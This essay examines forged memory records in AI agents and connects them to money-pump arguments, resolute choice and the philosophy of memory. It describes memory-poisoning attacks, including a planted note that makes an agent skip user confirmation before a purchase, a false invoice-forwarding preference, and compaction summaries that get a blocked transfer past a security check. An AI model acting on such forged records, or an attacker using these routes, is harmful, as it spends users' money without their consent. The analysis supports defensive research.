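# Forged memory records and AI agents that keep past agreements

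## Agent memory, commitments and money pumps

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as making a payment or editing a file. Agents that work on a job for days keep notes and rely on them to know what they have done, planned and promised, so anyone able to edit the notes can change what the agents do next.

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) used an agent that had to confirm with the user before completing a purchase. They planted an entry in its memory that marked this confirmation as complete. The agent read the entry, skipped the confirmation and went ahead with the purchase. The entry contained no command and looked like one of the agent's own working notes. It was a forged record, which is an entry for an agreement, approval or decision that never took place, or a false account of one that did.

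Some of an agent's old notes record commitments, meaning earlier plans, promises or permissions that the agent treats as reasons to act now. Taking old notes less seriously, the natural response to forged records, can also weaken these commitments. An agent that drops its commitments whenever something better turns up is open to a much older kind of exploitation, the money pump, and other people have little reason to make deals with it.

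### Where an agent's past comes from

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. (A beta option now keeps the conversation on the server, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.) The guide adds that earlier turns under Claude's name don't have to come from Claude, because the developer can write them.

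That is convenient for developers, but it also accounts for most of the security problem, because the model has no memory of its own to check the transcript against. If the transcript falsely shows the model making a promise, the model has no independent way to find out.

The harness is the program around the model. It stores the history, builds the model's input and carries out the actions the model requests. For a short job, the harness can resend the whole history. The history of a long job is too long for the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness therefore needs persistent memory, which is stored text that outlasts a session and goes back to the model later. Each entry in this memory is called a record.

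The simplest store is a folder of files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory in which Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files. Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's application performs them on storage that the developer controls. Whenever the tool is on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction telling the model to look at the memory directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment, along with any progress not yet saved in the files. This is sensible for an agent that may lose its context, but it also means that the agent reads its files before it has looked at anything that could contradict them.

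A folder of notes becomes impractical once it holds thousands of entries. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes the dominant alternative, a searchable database with a vector index. Software converts each record into a list of numbers, so that records with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the current request in the same way, finds the few closest records and adds them to the model's input. A close match in meaning doesn't show that a record is true or who wrote it. Some designs also store provenance, meaning where a record came from and who wrote it. In *Agentic Memory* (2026), each new record carries a timestamp and source information, but the system still retrieves records by similarity of meaning.

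Compaction replaces a long working history with a short summary so that the agent can carry on. In Anthropic's version, Claude itself writes the summary (Anthropic, *Compaction overview*). Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, put the summary back into the conversation as a user message (Codex does so when it compacts locally). The model's paraphrase of everything it has read, including strangers' web pages, therefore appears where the user's messages normally go. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) identifies a related gap in coding agents: the summary format has no field for origin, so a note from a project's README file looks exactly like a note from the user.

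### Writing, retrieving, acting

A record does nothing by sitting in a store. Somebody or something has to write it, the harness has to retrieve it, and the agent has to act on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, put the cycle into two short formulas. Before session $t$, the harness retrieves

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the user's request, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory as the previous session left it, and $\rho$ is whatever search method the system uses. The agent then works with $c_t$ in front of it. When the session ends, the harness updates the store:

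$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the full transcript of the session, and $U$ covers any extracting, merging or rewriting that the memory system does. The transcript includes every web page, email and tool result the agent read, so a stranger with no access to the memory store can still get text into it.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four routes by which an agent writes to memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, or follow a standing policy from its developer to save whatever seems relevant. Compaction may carry the material over. The agent may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. This last route matters most because a stored procedure directly governs what the agent does on the next similar task. An explicit instruction fixes the content of the record, while on the other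 three routes what is kept depends on the model's judgement.

An attack works only if a false record gets into the store, is retrieved, and then influences the agent. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the attack would work about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An experiment that starts with the record already in the store skips the first step, so its success rate is not comparable with that of an experiment in which the attacker can only send an email.

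The same cycle separates memory poisoning from ordinary prompt injection. Prompt injection places hostile instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Memory poisoning puts false or hostile content into the agent's persistent memory. One message can do both. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email with the false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the supposed preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. According to Dash and colleagues, an injection must be in the context each time it works, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write.

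### Trading in circles

The classic argument for letting old records govern present actions starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ordinary preferences can produce such a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man with three job offers. A is fascinating and badly paid, B is middling on both counts, and C is dull and very well paid. He chooses the more interesting job when the difference in pay is modest and the better-paid job when the difference is large, so he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

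Suppose the agent starts with C and 100 in cash, and will pay 1 for any swap to something it prefers. A trader offers B for C, which leaves the agent with 99. The trader then offers A for B, which leaves 98, and C for A, which leaves 97. The agent has C again but is 3 poorer. Ten rounds would cost it 30. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The encyclopedia credits the argument to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955.

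An agent with no memory has no good defence while it keeps these preferences. At each offer it sees only what it holds and what it could swap it for, and the swap looks worthwhile. With a log of its trades, it can at least notice that it is about to pay for the thing it started with. A rule against buying back anything it has paid to give up would stop the losses after two swaps, leaving it with A and 98 in cash. By its own ranking it would still be worse off than at the start, because it prefers C to A and it began with C and more money.

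The agent does better if it plans to swap once and then stop. It ends up with B and 99, which it prefers to C and 100. But when the trader comes back and offers A, the agent has to turn down a swap it would like to make at that moment.

The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. His *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) contrasts it with two other ways of choosing over time. A myopic chooser makes plans without considering how it will predictably choose later, so it gets money-pumped. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and adopts only plans it will carry out, if necessary by paying to bind itself in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser instead fits its later choices to the plan it adopted, so it gets the plan's benefit without paying to bind itself.

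McClennen grants that sophistication protects against money pumps and objects mainly to its disadvantages. The encyclopedia, however, cites later versions of the argument in which an agent with looped preferences loses money even though it correctly anticipates every offer.

McClennen has to give up a principle that he calls separability, which says that the right choice at any point is the one the agent would make if it faced the same options with no history. Many decision theorists regard this as a basic requirement of rationality. A language model with an empty memory can only choose this way, since it faces every decision fresh. Carrying out an earlier plan presupposes memory, as Adrian Piper points out in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, and an AI agent's memory is stored text.

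McClennen's resolute agent sticks to its plan if events unfold as it expected, but new information about outcomes can release it from the plan. McClennen also concedes that an agent that doubts its own capacity for rational choice has a weaker case for being resolute.

In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), McClennen reports critics' objection that resolute choice is impossible: agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, because when the moment comes they will choose as if from scratch. For software, this seems to be partly an engineering problem. A harness can show the model its plan again at every step, or use ordinary code to block any swap outside the plan. In *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, Jaffray (2013) proposed ways to implement resolute choice that rule out money pumps and remain practical to compute.

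Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman raise a different challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they doubt that a prior plan is essential, since it may be enough for the agent to stop somewhere in good time. Even if they are right, the agent still needs some record of how far it has gone to stop in time.

### Why others care

Resolute choice also matters to the other party in a deal. McClennen shows this with a game. Player A can act alone, in which case both players get 3, or can open a joint venture. If A opens it and Player B joins in, A can then either carry out the plan, which gives each player 4, or take the proceeds, which gives A 5 and B 1. If B holds back instead, A's best reply leaves both with 2.

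Suppose both players know that A will always do what is best for A at the last move. B expects A to grab and so doesn't join. A foresees this and never starts the venture, so both end up with 3 when they could have had 4. B would have joined if it could have been sure of A's last move. A could pay a third party to guarantee its good behaviour, but the fee would reduce the gain. A player that reliably keeps its word gets the 4 without paying a fee.

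An agent that reopens its agreements in every session is in A's position. People who might order from it, lend to it or share work with it have to allow for the chance that it will not honour its promises in the next session. Reliable records fix that problem, but they also give attackers a target, because an agent that keeps its agreements will also keep a forged one.

### Tampering and resets

Agent memory systems mostly handle one record at a time. Mansour (2026) observes in *Is Agent Memory a Database?* that they inherit the operations of ordinary databases, which create, read, update and delete individual records but do not act on the memory as an evolving whole. An attacker can misuse each operation that changes the memory.

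The trading agent plans to swap once and then stop. Inserting means adding a record of something that never happened, such as a user's approval for further swaps. Altering means changing part of a genuine record, for example so that a limit of one swap becomes thirty. Deleting means removing a record. If the plan and the trade log both disappear, the agent again judges each offer on its own, and the money pump restarts. Deletion is hard to catch with a defence that looks for false statements, because every remaining record may be true.

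None of this requires an attacker to break into the system. Fei and colleagues describe a banking agent that read a hostile instruction in a transaction record. A security check blocked the resulting transfer, but the compaction summary then listed it as unfinished work. The check treated the summary as the user's request and permitted the transfer. An attacker can also delete records without direct access. *Compaction Laundering* mentions, but does not test, an attack that pushes the turn that would contradict a forged one out of the history.

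The obvious repair is to reset the agent to an earlier or empty state, but the effect depends on what is reset. A context reset clears the current session but not the agent's stored memory. It removes a prompt injection that exists only in the conversation, but leaves a forged record in a memory file intact. An agent instructed to read its files first will read that record again at the start of the next session.

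Consumer products offer memory wipes. Anthropic tells users in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that they can reset Claude's memory at any time, or read, edit and delete single files. A complete wipe removes the forged record from the store along with every genuine plan and promise, which leaves the trading agent with no log and no limit on its swaps.

A rollback restores a saved copy of the agent's state. It removes the forgery only if the copy is older than the forgery. It also erases the agent's record of any legitimate agreements it has made since the copy was saved, though the other parties will still remember them.

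## Theory: how keeping agreements lets a forged record cause a loss

An agent that honours every agreement in its memory is safe only as long as nobody tampers with that memory. How the tampering causes a loss depends on whether the attacker deletes, alters or inserts a record.

### Deleting, altering and inserting

Deleting the plan and the trade log restarts the money pump for the trading agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Jaffray's definition helps to explain why. In it, the victim of a money pump pays a fee to return to a decision position identical to an earlier one. While the log survives, the agent never returns to quite the same position, because it can see that it has already completed the cycle once. Without the log, the only sign of the earlier trades is that the agent has less cash.

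Money pump arguments assume separability, the principle that McClennen gives up. Under separability, an agent can remember its past but can't let it affect its choice. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects, not quite accurately, that the arguments succeed only because they rule out memory, which would let an agent make a plan and stick to it. Deleting the log of an agent that rejects separability has the same effect as imposing separability, because the agent no longer has any history to guide it.

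Altering a record changes the terms the agent follows. If the attacker raises the limit from one swap to thirty, the agent goes through the cycle ten times, keeping to its plan throughout, and stops with C and 70 of its original 100 in cash.

These examples rely on looped preferences, but tampering can also cause a loss for an agent with coherent preferences. If an attacker deletes the agent's record of paying a bill, the agent pays again. If the attacker changes the price in an order from 50 to 500, the agent overpays by 450. If the attacker inserts a false record of an unpaid bill for 200, the agent loses 200 in a single step, without any trades.

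A loss of this kind doesn't show that anything is wrong with the agent's preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) counts a money pump as evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because anyone can lose to somebody who knows more. A forger always knows something the agent doesn't, which is that the agreement never happened. Making the agent's preferences more coherent would not help, because it lacks accurate information about its own past.

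### When honouring every record pays

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate the trade-off. Suppliers deliver goods worth 30 to an agent, which pays 10 for them afterwards. They deal only with agents that they expect to pay, so an agent that honours genuine agreements gains 20 on each, compared with one that ignores them. Honouring a forged agreement means paying 200 for nothing. If $p$ is the probability that a record is genuine, honouring it pays only if

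$$20p > 200(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.91. (How an agent should arrive at $p$ is the subject of the next section.)

Suppose that 49 records in 50 are genuine, and that honouring a genuine record gains 20 while honouring a forged one loses 200. Honouring every record then gains an average of 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 per record and loses 0.02 × 200 = 4, for a net gain of 15.6. Ignoring every record gains nothing. A perfect check would prevent the average loss of 4, so it is worth using if it costs less than 4 per record.

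Without a check, the agent should honour every recorded agreement, which is why forgery can be profitable. Over 50 records, the agent makes 980 from genuine agreements and loses 200 to forgeries. The remaining 780 is far better than having no suppliers. The forger profits as long as a forgery costs less to make than the forger's share of the 200.

An agent with 49 genuine records can also honor four forged ones and still end up 180 ahead of where it would be if it ignored all its records. A fifth forgery would leave it worse off than ignoring them. A lone forger would therefore do well to stop at four. Several forgers working separately have less reason to hold back, because each keeps its own gains while all of them are harmed when the agent loses trust in its records.

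The forger can also ask for more money. If one record in 50 is forged, honouring every record is better than ignoring them all as long as the forged one costs less than 980. A spending cap limits this loss. If no record can cost the agent more than 50 without a separate check, honouring an unchecked record is better than ignoring it whenever $p$ is above about 0.71.

An imperfect check may still be worth having, but wrongly rejecting genuine records can outweigh its benefit. A check that catches 90% of forgeries prevents a loss of 3.6 per record. If it also rejects 5% of genuine records, the agent loses 0.98, leaving a net gain of about 2.6. If it rejects 20% of them, the agent loses 3.92 and would be better off without the check even if it were free.

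### Four rules for the same fifty records

The agent could follow one of four rules: choose afresh each time; foresee its later choices and plan around them; keep every recorded plan; or keep only the plans it can authenticate. The table applies each rule to the 49 genuine agreements and one forgery. The figures are based on an assumed cost of 5 per deal for binding oneself in advance and 2 per record for a perfect check.

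| Rule | Genuine agreements | Forged record | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Choose afresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Foresee and plan around | 735 | 0 | 735 |
| Keep every recorded plan | 980 | −200 | 780 |
| Keep only authenticated plans | 882 | −2 | 880 |

An agent that makes each choice without regard to past agreements gains nothing by paying for goods it already has, so suppliers refuse to deal with it, as Player B did in McClennen's game. The agent would also ignore a forged bill, because it would gain nothing by paying that either.

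The foreseeing agent knows it would be tempted not to pay, so it places the money with a third party before the supplier ships anything. It clears 15 on each deal after the fee. It never set money aside for the forged bill, and it sees no reason to pay when the demand comes. McClennen objects to this kind of choice because of the fee, but paying the fee also protects the agent from forged promises. If the fee were below about 4.08 per deal, the agent's rule would do better than keeping every recorded plan.

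That protection covers forged promises but not forged facts. A false record of a 500 penalty for late payment gives even an agent that does not care about keeping promises a reason to pay 200 today. Authenticating each surviving record also does not reveal whether somebody has removed one.

Foresight protects an agent less well against money pumps when its preferences form a loop. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) presents a pump that works on agents who plan ahead, provided that the trader is persistent. Gustafsson describes another, in which the trading agent starts with C and the trader first offers to go away for a payment of 1. If the agent refuses, it can swap C for A for free. If it refuses that too, it can swap C for B or keep C.

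The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take B because it prefers B to C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between A and B, and it would take A. This makes the first offer a choice between paying 1 to keep C and ending up with A. The agent prefers to keep C, so it pays 1 for something it already had.

A resolute agent plans to refuse every offer and keeps both C and its money. If an attacker deletes that plan after the first refusal, the agent takes A, which it likes less than C. An agent that expects the deletion has a reason to pay the 1 at the start, so a believable threat to delete the plan may be enough to make it lose money.

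### A false record of a refusal

A forged record can also make an agent with incomplete preferences turn down something good. For some pairs of options, such an agent neither prefers one nor regards the two as equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course, and still can't when the holiday is extended to seven days.

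An agent that makes bookings for Kay might swap a seven-day holiday for the course, and later swap the course for a six-day holiday. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a day. To prevent this, Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes the rule that an agent should never choose an option that ranks below one it has turned down. He proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive (free of loops, among other things) and the agent knows what offers are coming and can predict its own choices. Such an agent would have turned down the seven-day holiday only if it could later get something that didn't rank below it.

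Now suppose the agent has booked a five-day holiday for Kay, and a travel company offers six days at the same price. An attacker has inserted a forged record of the agent turning down seven. If the agent applied Thornley's rule to every choice, the rule would forbid both the five days and the six. If the agent applies it only to accepting new offers, it refuses the six-day holiday and keeps the five-day one, although Kay would prefer six. The proof doesn't rule out this loss, because it assumes the seven-day holiday really was available.

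An agent that knew all the offers in advance could spot this forgery, since it would never have refused seven days with only five and six to come. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, prove more generally that if an agent's surroundings can edit its memory, a history containing an action the agent would not have taken must have been tampered with. But real agents seldom know what offers are coming. A false refusal with a sensible reason attached, such as hoping for a place on the painting course, would look like the agent's own decision.

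### Whether the case for commitment covers forged agreements

McClennen, in a passage that Jaffray quotes, describes resolute choice as a cooperative arrangement between an agent's present self and its future selves. One self gives something up, and the agent does better over time. A forger is not one of those selves, so when the agent keeps a forged agreement, it takes a loss that benefits no earlier or later version of itself.

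Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to defend commitment. A donor will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The money depends only on the intention, so by morning, drinking the toxin would make you ill and gain you nothing. But if you know you won't drink it, you can't sincerely intend to, and you don't get the money. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to drink, which many philosophers find absurd.

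His test is whether honouring an assurance leaves you better off than if you had never given one. Drinking the toxin passes, because you are better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither. A promise to meet somebody no matter what fails the test if, when you made it, you had forgotten that you needed the time to prepare for an important interview.

Gauthier does not discuss false memories, but the test applies to them fairly clearly. An agent that pays a forged bill for 200 is 200 worse off than if it had made no promise, and in fact it made none. An agent with a forged record of the toxin deal can detect the forgery by checking its bank balance and finding the million dollars missing. This suggests an easy precaution, which is to check for what the agent got in return, preferably somewhere other than its memory. A forger can add a false delivery record as well as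 a bill, but the agent can still check the warehouse and find that the goods aren't there.

The test is weaker against altered records. Gauthier imagines that you offer $100 for an object the seller would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to you, he thinks you should pay what you offered, because otherwise nobody could rely on your offers. But suppose you really offered $50, and a forger changed the record to $99. Paying $99 still leaves you slightly better off than no deal, so the altered price passes the test, and the forger can take almost all of your gain from the deal.

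An agent that keeps every recorded commitment would also carry out recorded threats, even when doing so harms it. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if the neighbour stops helping. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than never having made it, so carrying it out fails the test. An attacker could therefore harm the agent without taking any money, by inserting a record of a threat that makes it cut off a business partner.

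Gustafsson rejects resolute choice even for genuine plans. He considers six versions of it and finds them all implausible as replies to money-pump arguments. One of his main objections is that having adopted a plan does not by itself give an agent a reason to follow it later. If so, a forged record of a decision gives no reason either. The objection seems strongest for plans that an agent makes for itself. A supplier who has delivered goods relying on a promise has a claim that doesn't depend on the agent's loyalty to its own past decisions.

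The versions also differ in how much they expose an agent to forgery. In what Gustafsson calls the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. He objects that people plainly can depart from their plans, and that binding oneself is an extra option, which may have a downside. If a harness binds the agent in this way but reads the plan from a memory that the attacker can edit, the forged plan binds the agent even when the model detects that something is wrong.

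Under the Conservative Approach, the agent follows a plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it, so a forger can do much less. Kay's agent would accept the six-day holiday, because Kay prefers it to five days. A forged plan could still lead the agent from the seven-day holiday to the course and then to the six-day holiday, since neither swap goes against a preference.

### Agreements that an agent only seems to remember

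All this assumes that somebody knows which records are forged, but the agent usually doesn't. Ross, in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, considers whether a person's duty depends on the facts or on what the person believes about them. He once thought it depended on the facts, but the philosopher H. A. Prichard changed his mind, partly with the example of a driver who ought to slow down when coming out of a side road, even if the main road turns out to be empty.

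When Ross uses promise-keeping as an example, he does not discuss promises that nobody made. On his later view, though, an agent that sincerely believes it promised to pay has a duty to try, even if the record is forged. The driver's case also supports the precaution that an agent ought to check a record before sending money if it thinks the record might be forged and could easily check.

Gauthier's theory reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He judges ways of deliberating by their overall effect on how well the agent does, and counts an action as rational if it comes from the best of them. As Parfit (2001) describes the view, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that we can expect to benefit us. In the illustration, an agent that cannot check its records does best by honouring all of them, so paying the forged bill would be rational even though it turns out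 badly.

Gauthier considers an objector, possibly Parfit, who holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. On that view, the agent should adopt the habit of paying, but paying the forged bill is still a mistake. Gauthier and the objector recommend the same policy, so the agent's builder has little need to settle the dispute. If a perfect check costs less than 4 per record, honouring unchecked records is no longer the best policy, so Gauthier's argument no longer supports it.

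Another defence appeals to the value of not reopening decisions. Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, notes that people go back to assembling furniture after lunch, or stop at a bookshop as planned, without deliberating again. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments for resoluteness that rest on the rationality of not reconsidering. An agent that reconsidered every note would get very little done. But skipping deliberation is justified only if the agent has already thought the matter through, and an agent relying on a forged record never has.

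An agent might avoid relying on records of its plans. White (2017) discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who gets $10,000 for each imperceptible increase in an electric current and could end up in agony. White argues that what he should do is not guided by any plan or intention he has actually adopted. If that is right, a record of a plan gives the agent no reason to follow the plan, whether the record is genuine or forged. Debts would be harder to treat this way, because whether a supplier delivered the goods is a fact about the past, and a record may be the agent's only evidence of it.

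Very little work seems to address forged promises directly. Research on commitment is mostly about whether an agent should keep a promise or plan that it really did make. Orseau and Ring come closest, showing that tampering can go undetected if it fits the way the agent normally behaves, but they study false memory in general. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a principal who restricts an AI agent's memory so that the agent can't be sure whether it has done a task before. The principal does this to test the agent, and nobody forges an agreement.

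Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* addresses the opposite problem of how AI models could come to trust honest offers from companies. Solving either problem makes the other harder. An agent that has learned to doubt records of agreements will also doubt some genuine ones, including its developer's.

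## Theory: how far to trust a memory that could have been replaced

Whether an agent benefits from honouring a remembered agreement depends on how likely the agreement is to be genuine. This is hard to judge when someone may have tampered with the memory, because the memory is often the only evidence that there was an agreement. Philosophers have mostly debated the problem using a thought experiment about a journey.

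### Two paths to Shangri-La

The story comes from Frank Arntzenius's *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003). By law, travellers may enter Shangri-La only if they no longer know, once inside, which way they came. The guardians toss a fair coin to choose the route. On heads, the traveller goes by the mountains and keeps every memory of the journey. On tails, the traveller goes by the sea, and at the gate the guardians replace those memories with memories of the mountains. The traveller knows all this before setting out.

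Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, considers a traveller called Hugh, whose coin lands heads. On the road Hugh can see the mountains, so he is certain which way he is going. In the city he still remembers them, and nobody has touched his mind. But he would have the same memories if he had come by sea, so they don't help him to tell the two journeys apart:

$$P(\text{mountains} \mid \text{memory}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5.$$

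Hugh seems bound to drop from certainty to one half at the gate, although nothing has happened to him there.

The same thing can happen with a loan. On heads, a friend lends you 200 and you spend it. On tails, the friend lends you nothing but has a false memory of the loan implanted in you. If you know about this arrangement, it seems you must think it only 50% likely that you owe the money, even when the loan was real.

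Hugh's change of mind breaks two well-known rules about credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning from evidence. If $P_0$ gives your credences before you learn $E$, and $P_1$ gives them afterwards, then for any claim $H$,

$$P_1(H) = P_0(H \mid E).$$

Hugh learns nothing new about his route at the gate, since he knew all along that he would arrive with memories of mountains. Under conditionalization, he should therefore stay certain of the route he took.

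Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, concerns the opinions you expect to have later:

$$P_0(H \mid P_1(H) = n) = n.$$

Under the reflection principle, if you are sure that your credence in something will be 0.5 tomorrow, it should be 0.5 today. Hugh knows on the road that he will be unsure of his route once he arrives, so the principle implies that he should be unsure already, even though he can see the mountains.

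### Memory as one more clue

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden accepts that Hugh's confidence should drop to one half, and gives up both rules. He holds that what people ought to believe at any moment depends only on their state of mind at that moment. Earlier opinions matter only through the traces they have left, and deserve no more deference than a stranger's. Hugh's memory of the mountains is therefore just a clue to how he travelled, and in this case it doesn't help him.

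In one of Hedden's arguments, a woman enters a teleporter in New York, and two exact copies of her step out, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the woman who went in. Hedden thinks we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe from her present evidence, without settling that dispute. Conditionalization ties people's credences to their own earlier ones, so we can't apply it to the copy until we know whether the original woman's credences count as her own.

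Ordinary forgetting is also a problem for conditionalization. You are certain today that you had cereal for breakfast. In ten years you will have forgotten it, but you probably won't have learned anything that counts against it. Under conditionalization you should still be certain, which Hedden calls crazy.

Defenders of conditionalization can reply that the rule covers only gaining evidence, not losing it. Hedden answers that we would then need another rule to cover Hugh. *Identity failure, functional forgetting and bogus stopping* (McCutcheon 2012) defends conditionalization with a general criticism of Arntzenius's paper. *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2004) had already replied to that paper. A blog post, *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, also denies that any of Arntzenius's five thought experiments requires departing from the rule. Its author believes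 that Arntzenius has since come to agree.

If Hedden is right, a threat of forgery harms honest lenders even when nobody carries it out. Let $g$ be the probability, before you consult your memory, that a loan was real, and let $f$ be the probability that somebody would implant a memory of it if it wasn't. Assuming that you always remember real loans, the probability that a remembered loan is real is

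$$p = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)f}.$$

With $g$ at 0.5 and $f$ at 0.05, $p$ is about 0.95. If $f$ rises to 0.2, $p$ falls to about 0.83, below the 0.91 needed to make honouring an agreement worthwhile in the earlier illustration. An honest lender would then go unpaid because the memory of the agreement might have been forged, so someone could ruin the lender's business just by making the threat of forgery believable.

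### Memory as a way of keeping facts

Weatherson thinks this gets the role of memory wrong. He remembers that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005, though he has forgotten how he found out. In his view, his evidence is the fact that they won, which he learned in 2005 and has kept since. He doesn't have to start from the impression of remembering it and work out whether the impression is accurate.

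Weatherson argues that if memories were clues that needed backing from evidence that memory is reliable, nobody could rely on them, because people's evidence about their memory comes from things they remember. He offers a second story about Shangri-La to argue against the possibility that memories are clues that need no backing.

At the foot of the paths, every traveller now has to choose between Vegemite and Marmite. Sati chooses Vegemite and goes by the mountains. Only travellers who choose Marmite have their route decided by a coin toss, and those who then go by sea get false memories of crossing the mountains and of always having preferred Vegemite. Sati hears about this when she arrives. Joe chose Marmite and was sent by sea after the toss, and he now has the same impressions as Sati.

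If evidence consists only of present impressions, Sati and Joe have the same evidence and should be equally confident that they crossed the mountains. Weatherson finds this implausible. He thinks Sati knows which way she came because she knows that she chose Vegemite and that the guardians tamper only with people who didn't. Joe has no such knowledge, though he would give the same account of himself.

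But Weatherson reaches the same verdict as Hedden about Hugh. The guardians told Hugh that he would have false memories if the coin had landed the other way, and this gives him a reason to distrust his memory. On Weatherson's account, a fact stays in your evidence if you once knew it, you have met no significant evidence against it, and you have no good reason to doubt your memory. He admits he is puzzled about why doubt should have this effect if memory only preserves evidence and isn't a source of it.

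Suppose Sati has a bank loan and hears that forgers are targeting the memories of another bank's customers. She can still trust her memory of what she owes, and her lender gets paid. Joe is a customer of the other bank, but his forged memories include always having banked with Sati's. He pays a debt he doesn't owe, for reasons that seem to him the same as hers.

Weatherson also considers a man who believes that the Houston Astros won in 2005, because a hacked browser gave him the wrong result. He has since forgotten where the belief came from. Weatherson accepts, without much enthusiasm, that the man's evidence is his apparent memory. The other candidates are the Astros' win, which never happened, and the browser's report, which he has forgotten. Someone who once read a forged contract and now remembers only the debt is in much the same position. The belief may still be rational, but it has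 weaker support than a genuine memory would give.

These advantages may not extend to written records. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett describes a detective who concludes from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. When he reports this to the chief of police, he no longer has the clues in mind. Barnett thinks the detective's belief is still only as good as those clues. The chief has only the detective's word, and so needs reasons to think the detective is sincere and reliable.

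Years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, and finds Plum's name in his old diary. Barnett compares him to the chief because the entry is now testimony, even though he wrote it himself, and he needs grounds for trusting whoever wrote it. If Barnett is right, the reader of a written note of a promise should trust it only as far as they have reasons to, even on a theory that gives genuine memories a special standing. If somebody could have forged the handwriting, the reader also has to ask whether they wrote the note.

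### Staying certain

Wolfgang Schwarz gives the strongest defence of Hugh's certainty in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. He accepts that your beliefs should depend on your evidence, but denies that this has to be the evidence you have now. Hugh may therefore go on relying on what he saw from the road, even though his present memories are useless as evidence of it.

Schwarz illustrates the difference with two robots that collect tennis balls. One keeps the location of a basket in its register until it finds evidence that the basket has moved. The other erases its register at every moment and refills it with whatever its sensors detect, so it loses the basket whenever it turns away from it. The first robot collects more balls, and Schwarz sees nothing irrational in its method. A reader of the post objected that information in the register is surely present evidence too.

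The sea traveller is a harder case for Schwarz, who discusses it in *What if I went by the Sea?*. If the guardians implant only vivid images of mountains, he thinks the traveller should ignore them and remain confident that they came by sea. But if the guardians also implant the belief, a traveller who keeps old beliefs until they learn something relevant will keep the false one. If the coin lands tails nine times in ten, then over many journeys, travellers who bet that they came by the mountains will lose 90% of the time. Schwarz concedes that people who rely on present evidence seem to recover better here.

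A variation by David Chalmers sharpens the contrast by adding a second coin, which decides whether the guardians swap a traveller's memories for memories of the other path. Each coin lands tails nine times in ten, and tails means going by sea on the first coin and a memory swap on the second. The chance of going by sea and ending up with mountain memories is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the chance of going by the mountains and keeping the memories is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. On present evidence alone, a traveller with mountain memories should be almost 99% sure of having come by sea. Schwarz holds that a traveller who did cross the mountains should stay certain of it and conclude that the second coin landed heads.

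*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025) argues that you shouldn't revise a belief because of information that you rightly considered irrelevant to it beforehand. It also argues that people who follow only their present evidence could manipulate their own beliefs. For example, somebody who finds a lump in their neck could have 100 copies of themselves made, each with a harmless lump, and then become confident that they are one of the copies and that their lump is therefore harmless.

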